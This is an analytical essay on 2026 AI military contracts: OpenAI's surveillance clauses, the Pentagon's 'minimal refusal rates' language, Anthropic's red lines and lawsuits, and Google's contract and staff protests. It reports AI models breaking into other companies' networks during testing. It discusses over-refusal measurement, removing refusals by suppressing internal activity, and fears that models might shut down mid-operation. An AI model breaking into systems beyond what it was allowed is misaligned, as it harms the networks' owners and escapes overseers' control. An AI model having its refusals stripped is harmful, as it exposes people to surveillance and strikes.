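On paper, that addresses Jain's example. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed to the word "intentionally". The government has maintained for years that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally while spying on foreigners. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word was a "get out of jail free card". "Tracking" is also open to argument. If a court took it to mean following someone over time, a single question about who visited a certain mosque last week might not count.

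OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the models without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained such a provision, since it would prevent the Pentagon from using the models for intelligence analysis in the war with Iran. Neither of the clauses OpenAI published that day mentions the agencies.

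Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* concluded that OpenAI's best argument may be its control of the safety stack. Tillipman noted that the published text doesn't settle who prevails if a classifier in that stack blocks something lawful that the Pentagon wants to do. The Pentagon can cite "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI can cite its "full discretion". She also noted that the Pentagon had objected to Anthropic on the grounds that a private company shouldn't constrain the military, yet it then signed a deal that appears to give OpenAI considerable control over how the system works.

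Tillipman explains that even a clause that merely repeats the law still gives OpenAI a remedy it wouldn't otherwise have, because OpenAI can treat a violation as a breach of contract. But vague terms make it harder for OpenAI to walk away from a military customer. It would have to be fairly sure of winning first, since it could owe damages if a court disagreed.

### Two people at OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the deal in March 2026. She said publicly that AI has an important role in national security, and she didn't oppose military work as such. She objected that OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails, and that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation.

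Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that he would rather AI companies worked on science, health care and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and that if someone had to do that work, he would prefer it not be OpenAI. He answered questions about the contract in public, but when a reporter from Transformer looked for the clause that prohibited bulk analysis of Americans' data, Barak couldn't point to one. He said that OpenAI and the Pentagon both interpreted the contract as prohibiting it.

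Unlike Kuipers, Kalinowski objected to something that OpenAI could have fixed. After protests from users and employees, the company had already tightened the contract's surveillance language by the time she left. This is some evidence that people inside a lab can improve a contract by objecting, although in this case they objected after it was signed.

### Document P00003

The dispute over refusals began with the same Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that made the labs' 2025 contracts public. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003. One section lists what OpenAI had to deliver, including "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The section defines mission models as models made for national security work that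 "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the Pentagon didn't want the models to refuse.

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded version of P00003. It is unclear whether The Intercept received the same text that OpenAI agreed to that day.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appears to be an earlier draft that the Pentagon proposed. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and the signed contract doesn't contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

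When The Intercept asked the government to confirm that the document was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full account of the mistake but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had provided it when The Intercept published its article.

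The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI says it has never agreed to such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase "does not appear in any active" contract with OpenAI. His statement would be true even if the phrase had been in force from February 6 until the new version of February 27. That version has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it.

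OpenAI's account is plausible. Drafts of one amendment can easily carry the same number, and a records office could release the wrong one. It's harder to explain why the government's lawyer confirmed it. Either side could settle the matter by publishing the one relevant paragraph of the signed February 6 text, which would reveal nothing about military operations. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the government.) In both accounts, someone at the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, which is the most important point for safety researchers.

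### What a refusal rate measures

Testers measure a model's refusal rate by giving it a fixed set of requests and calculating the share it declines. This rate doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals of legitimate requests from refusals that prevent harm.

Military users probably get mistaken refusals often. A medic might ask how nerve agents affect the body, or an analyst might ask for a summary of a captured explosives manual. A model trained for the public may refuse both, because answering the same requests from a stranger could be dangerous.

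Suppose testers write 1,000 requests, of which 900 are legitimate and 100 would cause serious wrongful harm if answered, such as a request to list journalists to spy on. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Legitimate requests refused (of 900) | Harmful requests refused (of 100) | Refusal rate | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 95 | 18.5% | 5 |
| Retrained to judge context better | 9 | 95 | 10.4% | 5 |
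| Loosened across the board | 50 | 54 | 10.4% | 46 |
| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The retrained model and the loosened model have the same refusal rate, but the loosened one carries out about nine times as many harmful requests. The retrained model carries out the same number of harmful requests as the original and refuses a tenth as many legitimate ones. A model with perfect judgment would refuse 10% of this set, so a buyer who insists on a lower rate is asking for a model that carries out some harmful requests.

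"Minimal" could therefore mean as few refusals as possible while keeping the safeguards, or as few as possible even if that means removing them. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the phrase likely refers to "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the released text doesn't rule out the milder reading. A contract could remove the ambiguity by setting separate targets for legitimate requests refused and harmful requests carried out.

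If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, removing every safeguard against them would lower the refusal rate by at most one percentage point, so someone watching only that rate might not notice.

Having two targets would still leave the hardest question open, because people disagree about which refusals are mistaken and which prevent harm. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is clearly the right response to a member of the public. A targeting officer in a lawful war would call the refusal a mistake, while an opponent of the war would say it prevented harm. The officer's view normally prevails under an "all lawful uses" clause, unless OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack covers the case.

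### Capability spillover

Reducing mistaken refusals is ordinary alignment work. A developer teaches the model to tell a medic from a poisoner and to take account of what its operator says about its users. If this succeeds, the model is safer in the sense that it does what its developers intended, but it's also a better military tool, even if nobody intended that. Opponents of defense money think this capability spillover affects much of alignment research.

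People in the field sometimes explain it by comparing interpretability to rocketry. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon requires much the same technology as hitting a chosen Soviet city, so engineers could improve missiles while thinking of their work as a great scientific adventure. Interpretability may be similar. Researchers look inside a model to find out whether it's safe, but a lab can use their tools to find where the model is inefficient and then build a more powerful one. The designers of Hyena, a more efficient kind of language model, tested their ideas partly on benchmarks from interpretability research. People who draw the analogy advise researchers to ask who will cite their work, because almost anyone can imagine a good use for it.

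The history of spaceflight is more mixed than the analogy suggests. Spacesuits and life support had little military value. Spy satellites had great military value, but they also let each superpower check that the other was keeping to arms agreements, which made both safer. An interpretability tool that helped outsiders check what a military model would do might have a similar benefit.

The refusal dispute is a better test than rockets because it suggests which parts of safety research the Pentagon wants. The White House has asked agencies to prioritize "steerability", and DARPA is paying for reliability. Both help whoever operates the model. A refusal can protect other people from the operator, and on the harsher reading of P00003, the Pentagon wanted as little of that protection as it could get. So the spillover argument is strongest against work on making models follow instructions. It's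 weaker against work on when a model should decline, but that work isn't harmless either, since someone who understands how a refusal arises can also remove it. Researchers stopped a model from promoting an invented dessert by suppressing part of its internal activity, and a similar method might suppress a refusal.

A company with a product contract can do more about this than a researcher who turns down a grant, because the company decides which model to hand over. If OpenAI's account is true, it used that power when it had the phrase removed.

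### Khlaaf and West on the word "safety"

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes a different objection, that AI companies and AI safety organizations have changed what "safety" means in a way that makes it easier to field dangerous military systems.

They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr gave engineers the job of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people, and left society to decide, through its political institutions, how much of that risk to accept. The accepted level is a risk threshold. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below the threshold in the setting where it's used. One common scale has four levels.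 The strictest allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 times that it's needed, and the loosest allows up to one failure in ten.

AI has no agreed thresholds of this kind, and Khlaaf and West argue that labs have filled the gap with their own measures. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm, including when it does what its makers intended, whereas people in AI often call a model safe if it follows human intentions or lacks certain dangerous abilities. Labs also borrow the term "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use. In their versions, labs claim, for example, that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining catastrophe. An official who sees the familiar term may approve a system that has only "a veneer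 of safety".

Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism". They say its supporters justify it by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks, and that it lets technologists decide which deaths are acceptable. Their main example of the danger is Gaza, where Israel used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which then helped select targets, even though such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic.

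The refusal dispute fits their argument. A model that refused nothing but mistranslated one message in twenty would satisfy a contract that specified only a refusal rate. That error rate falls within the loosest level on the engineers' scale.

Their case against alignment research itself is weaker. They write that it addresses what a system is meant to do, not the hazards that result, and they treat worries about models acting on their own as speculation. But a model that behaves well in tests and badly once deployed is a hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. Khlaaf cited those break-ins to The Intercept in 2026 as a reason to doubt that the labs are fit to build guardrails. The break-ins are also evidence that the worry about models acting on their own was justified.

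### Would unreliable military AI be worse?

Supporters of defense money reply to the spillover argument that unreliable military AI is worse for everyone. A model that misreads a message may get civilians or the soldiers relying on it killed. Khlaaf and West provide much of the evidence for this reply, arguing at length that error-prone systems endanger troops and civilians and may weaken the United States. But they want the military to hold AI to its established standards and keep AI out of uses where it can't meet them. Supporters expect the military to use AI regardless, so they want researchers to reduce the errors.

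As with cruise missile guidance, who is right depends partly on how much more the military uses a system once it works better. Halving the error rate saves lives only if use less than doubles. Suppose a military carries out 100 strikes with AI help and 10 hit the wrong target. If researchers halve the error rate to 5% and the number of strikes stays the same, 5 will hit the wrong target. If commanders come to trust the system and order 300 strikes, 15 will.

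Recent evidence favors the supporters on this point. In 2022 DARPA described trust as the key to adopting autonomous systems, which suggested that more reliable systems would be used much more widely. By 2026 Hegseth was ordering rapid adoption and accepting "imperfect alignment" as the lesser risk. If the Pentagon will field these models widely whether or not they are reliable, making them more reliable probably increases their use less than opponents feared, and it prevents some mistakes.

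But this reply only covers mistakes. Opponents also fear harm from a model that works perfectly, such as one that accurately sorts through the private lives of millions of people because an official told it to. Better reliability makes that harm worse. A refusal might prevent it, if the model's supplier has kept the right to let it refuse.

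## Anthropic's contract and its exclusion from defense work

Supporters of defense money argue that the military will use AI anyway, and that developers who take part can influence how. Anthropic's experience is the best test of this claim so far. It is a frontier lab that campaigns publicly for AI safety, and its model, Claude, was the first frontier model to run on classified networks. For about two years, its terms for the Pentagon included two firm restrictions on how Claude could be used. When the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause instead, Anthropic refused and lost the work.

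### Why Anthropic took defense work

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies have a legitimate interest in military AI, according to Platformer's column *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic. The company also hoped to lead a "race to the top", in which a lab with the best models and the strictest safeguards would encourage the rest of the industry to follow.

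American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It reached classified networks through Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

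Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defense, but wrote that current models are "not reliable enough" to power them (Fortune, 2026). He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted. The Free Press Journal quotes him as calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. AI can combine location data, browsing history and personal associations into a picture of anyone's life, and he argued that the law hasn't caught up with this capability.

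The first red line could therefore expire when the models improve. The second wouldn't, because better models make surveillance easier.

### What Anthropic could see

Judge Rita Lin described how this worked in her August ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Once Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it couldn't change the model, shut it down or read what users typed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new version themselves, and Anthropic only responded to their feedback and requests.

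Lin found that only the contract limited military use of Claude. If an official had used it to spy on Americans, Anthropic might well have learned of the spying from news reports.

Anthropic did have some influence through training. Fortune reported that the company had also built safeguards for the two red lines into its models, so Claude might have refused some requests by itself. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. But nobody has published how Claude Gov responded to requests that crossed a red line.

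Supporters of defense money hope that access will let researchers find and fix failures in real use. Anthropic had a product on classified networks but couldn't see what the product was doing there.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two red lines as recently as July, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

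Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a clash between them in early December over a hypothetical attack. Michael asked whether Anthropic, given its rule on autonomous weapons, would let the Pentagon use Claude to stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told him the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense.

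Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to a red line. Both sides could be describing the same conversation, because a software company might see an offer to grant exceptions by phone as flexible, while someone planning for a missile attack might find it absurd.

A court released the emails between Michael and Amodei on June 30, 2026, and the press reported on them in early July. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Michael telling Amodei in January that his guardrails were "just not workable" and that there was "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also wrote that the Pentagon makes no distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which ruled out a compromise based on that distinction. Amodei replied that "all lawful uses" wasn't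 good enough because American law allows some domestic surveillance. In late February he objected that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

The emails were mostly polite. Amodei said he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and was not second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

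Dellinger points out that Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, but it probably doesn't explain the Pentagon's position, since Hegseth demanded the same clause from every AI supplier in his January memo.

### From the Maduro raid to the ultimatum

The two sides also fell out over the January 3 raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The operation reportedly involved Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir what Claude had done. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

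Michael drew a different lesson from the episode, saying on a podcast that the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic had come as a shock (Fortune, 2026). He later wrote that the question to Palantir had raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic didn't accept "all lawful uses" by late afternoon on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing factories, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Platformer noted that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to buy and the other as too important to do without.

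Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on social media and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defense.

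Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Voters choose the president and Congress and can hold them to account in a way they can't with a company's executives. The Pentagon also says it must obey the law regardless of a supplier's policy, so the policy only adds a second, private authority.

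The Pentagon also has a practical argument. An official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception", meaning that commanders can't pause a mission to work out whether a supplier's terms cover it. Michael told a podcast that if Anthropic's values had shaped its model, he didn't want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons, though he was happy for Boeing to use it for commercial jets (Semafor reported both remarks). His position was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

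The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, makes a similar argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a problem arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It argued that a few uses are unsafe or undemocratic even when they are legal, and that it shouldn't have to supply a product for them. No federal statute deals with autonomous weapons, as Platformer's column notes, so the law allows a great deal in that area.

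Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability, because it had tested Claude and was in a good position to know where the model fails. Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to telling the military that it couldn't use a particular aircraft for a particular mission. But manufacturers do tell the military what their aircraft can't safely do, and people don't see that as taking over military decisions.

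The Pentagon's argument is stronger on surveillance, because a software company has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. But that argument only justifies buying from someone else, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, not punishing a company for declining to sell.

People who want a lasting ban on mass surveillance also shouldn't rely on a company's policy. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models without proven safety measures.

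### Two lawsuits, two results

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Lin heard one case in California, and the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the other. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
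| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Does this designation stand? | No | Yes |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the red lines for two years, given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and recorded no supply-chain risk. It raised the possibility of such a risk only after the dispute became public. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to stop doing business with the company. *US judge strikes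 down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government planned to appeal.

The appeals court read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small news site, summarizes the opinion. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't alter a model once it was deployed, but it shaped Claude's behavior each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also raised the "deeply sobering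 prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The majority's reasoning about training applies to every lab. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI and Google also shape their models through training, and outsiders can't fully explain those models either. Anthropic differed mainly in refusing the clause. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. She thought Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

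The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to sign. Michael's memo justifying the designation supports both readings, since he complained in it about Anthropic's terms and about its conduct in the press. Either way, Anthropic would probably have kept the work if it had dropped its limits.

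On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, filed a brief in support. They said the Pentagon had announced the penalty before writing its justification.

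The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Neither side appears to have announced a settlement.

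### Support from rival labs

In late February, employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI took its side in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own companies to hold the same two red lines. They argued that the Pentagon was dividing the labs by making each one fear that another would give in.

After Anthropic sued, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief in the California case. They warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and how someone could misuse it. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington, in their personal capacities. (Retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs there too.)

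This support carries some weight because these employees had no obvious commercial reason to help a competitor. But like the physicists who signed the pledge against Star Wars, the signers volunteered, so we can't tell how many of their colleagues agreed. The brief also defended a narrower position than the letter did, since someone could think Anthropic was wrong to refuse the clause and still object to the government punishing it.

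The letter took account of the main weakness of refusing alone. If all the leading labs had held the same red lines, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or force a company to comply. But a Pentagon official had already said on February 24 that xAI had agreed to classified use and that others were close to agreeing.

### How quickly rivals filled the gap

OpenAI signed its classified deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Smaller companies also benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for the Pentagon to process a Space Force contract, which came through within weeks of the dispute becoming public. "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up," the company's head said, though he suspected it had. Smack Technologies, a 19-person company that makes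 planning software for the Marine Corps, said military officials were asking for more demonstrations and faster work.

The replaceability argument was right that another company would supply the Pentagon, but replacing Claude took time. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and it presumably wouldn't have needed that long if another model could have taken over at once.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it that month. Amodei also had "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials about working together. Having a model that officials want evidently gives a lab access to them even after an official ban, but it hasn't restored the red lines.

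Anthropic's refusal may have affected later contracts. OpenAI, for example, announced red lines of its own. The public might never have heard about "all lawful uses" if Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause. A lab that had never worked with the Pentagon could also have criticized the clause, but reporters and employees paid attention to Anthropic because it had a major contract to lose. This is some evidence for the access argument, although Anthropic's influence came from refusing the clause.

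Refusing was also expensive for Anthropic, which told the court it could lose at least half of its defense-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall, if all the government's measures stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. Lin's ruling removed the widest measures, but other labs have seen how much a refusal can cost. Anthropic risked losing customers who had nothing to do with the military, a risk that a professor who turns down a research grant doesn't face.

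### What the red lines prevented

No public evidence shows that the Pentagon tried to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons while Anthropic's red lines were in force. Amodei wrote in February that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two red lines had not hindered the military's adoption of its models. The Pentagon said that the dispute had nothing to do with either use. If both statements were true, the red lines had not yet blocked any military use of Claude.

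The red lines may have had an effect that nobody recorded. A Pentagon lawyer who read the contract could have advised against a surveillance project before anyone proposed it to Anthropic. A limit can also be worth having before anyone wants to cross it, especially if the models are about to become good enough for the prohibited use. The Pentagon fought hard to remove the red lines, so it evidently thought they might matter someday.

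They still allowed most military work, including intelligence analysis and helping choose targets for a person to approve. Some of the worst harm from military AI could come from those uses.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could still use Claude during the phase-out period. Maven, a military AI system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

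Fox News reported that the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude had any part in choosing the school as a target, or whether a different system would have prevented the mistake.

The cause of the strike is also disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

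Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). His answer is believable, because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts. But it damages the access argument, because the head of a safety-minded lab couldn't say whether his own product had been involved in one of the most serious incidents of the war, four months after it happened.

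The red lines probably wouldn't have prevented the strike even if Claude did contribute to it. They prohibited weapons that select and attack targets without a person, and by the military's account a person approved these strikes. The military was striking 1,000 targets a day, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on the school, but the pace raises the question of how carefully they could check each target.

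If stale intelligence was the cause, it's the sort of failure that supporters hope access will help fix. A developer with the records could find out whether Claude had received the old information, whether it had produced any warning, and how to make the next version better at detecting that a building's use has changed. Anthropic would have needed the Pentagon to share those records. After an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about the Maduro raid, Michael cited the question as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

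## Google's classified contract and the researchers who left

Anthropic's leaders rejected the "all lawful uses" clause, but Google's leaders accepted it in April 2026. About 600 Google employees had asked the company not to sign, and several people later resigned. Opponents of defense money argue that it damages a lab's reputation and drives away its best people. That threat seemed to work at Google in 2018, when employees protested a Pentagon contract and won.

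### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze video from surveillance drones to help choose targets. Google employees who learned of the company's role wrote a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 people had signed by April and that about a dozen were resigning. The petition eventually reached about 4,000 signatures. Google said the contract was only a test but decided not to renew it.

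Google also responded to the staff by publishing AI principles that year, with a list headed "Applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google then dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because of those principles.

The protest didn't stop Maven. Palantir took on work that Google had given up, and the Maven system that the military used against Iran grew out of the same program. This is what the replaceability argument predicts. The protest still succeeded for employees who only wanted no part in choosing targets, but not for those who wanted the Pentagon to stop using AI for it.

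### The promises at DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, had made its own promises about military work. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner also recalls a 2018 public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The signers included DeepMind itself, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist.

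On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He later told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

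The first answer is a reason for changing a rule, and many people would accept it. The second is wrong, because the 2018 list named things Google would not do regardless of the benefits, and the 2025 version has no such list. Employees who objected to a contract in 2018 soon had a written rule to cite, but by 2026 they could only argue that Google had weighed the benefits badly.

### What Google signed

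The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the system isn't meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

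Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that lawyers who read the terms thought them the most permissive so far. The phrase "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and Google's didn't. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's published terms leave it unclear who would win a dispute over such a safeguard, whereas under Google's the Pentagon would. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and the rest might undercut the guarantee.

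Google defends the deal in general terms. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It also said that providing access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), Wang's (王, 2026) Chinese summary of the BBC's report. The spokesperson added that staff can raise concerns safely and that Google forbids retaliation.

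The terms are standard in that Google's competitors signed similar ones, but the Pentagon had set that standard less than four months earlier. A stronger defense, which Google hasn't made publicly, is that refusing had become dangerous. The Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, and Google sells to many of them. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, had guessed at this motive when Google dropped its weapons ban in 2025, though he said he had no inside information.

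### Why the second protest failed

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Analyzing drone video for Project Maven | Gemini on classified networks, for any lawful purpose |
| Signatures | More than 3,000 by April, about 4,000 in the end | About 600 before the deal, about 1,000 by early May |
| Google's rule on weapons | A ban, published after the protest | None since February 2025 |
| Rivals | No comparable rival had publicly lost business for refusing | OpenAI and xAI had signed; the Pentagon had punished Anthropic |
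| Result | Google let the contract end | Google signed and defended the deal |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that tech workers have less influence than they used to. Companies have laid people off and hope AI will replace some engineers. She also said Google learned from Maven and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so employees now find it harder to organize.

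Secrecy also helped. A DeepMind researcher anonymously told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly said it was negotiating or had signed one. That makes the two petitions hard to compare, because a smaller number of signatures could mean that fewer people objected or that fewer people knew about the deal.

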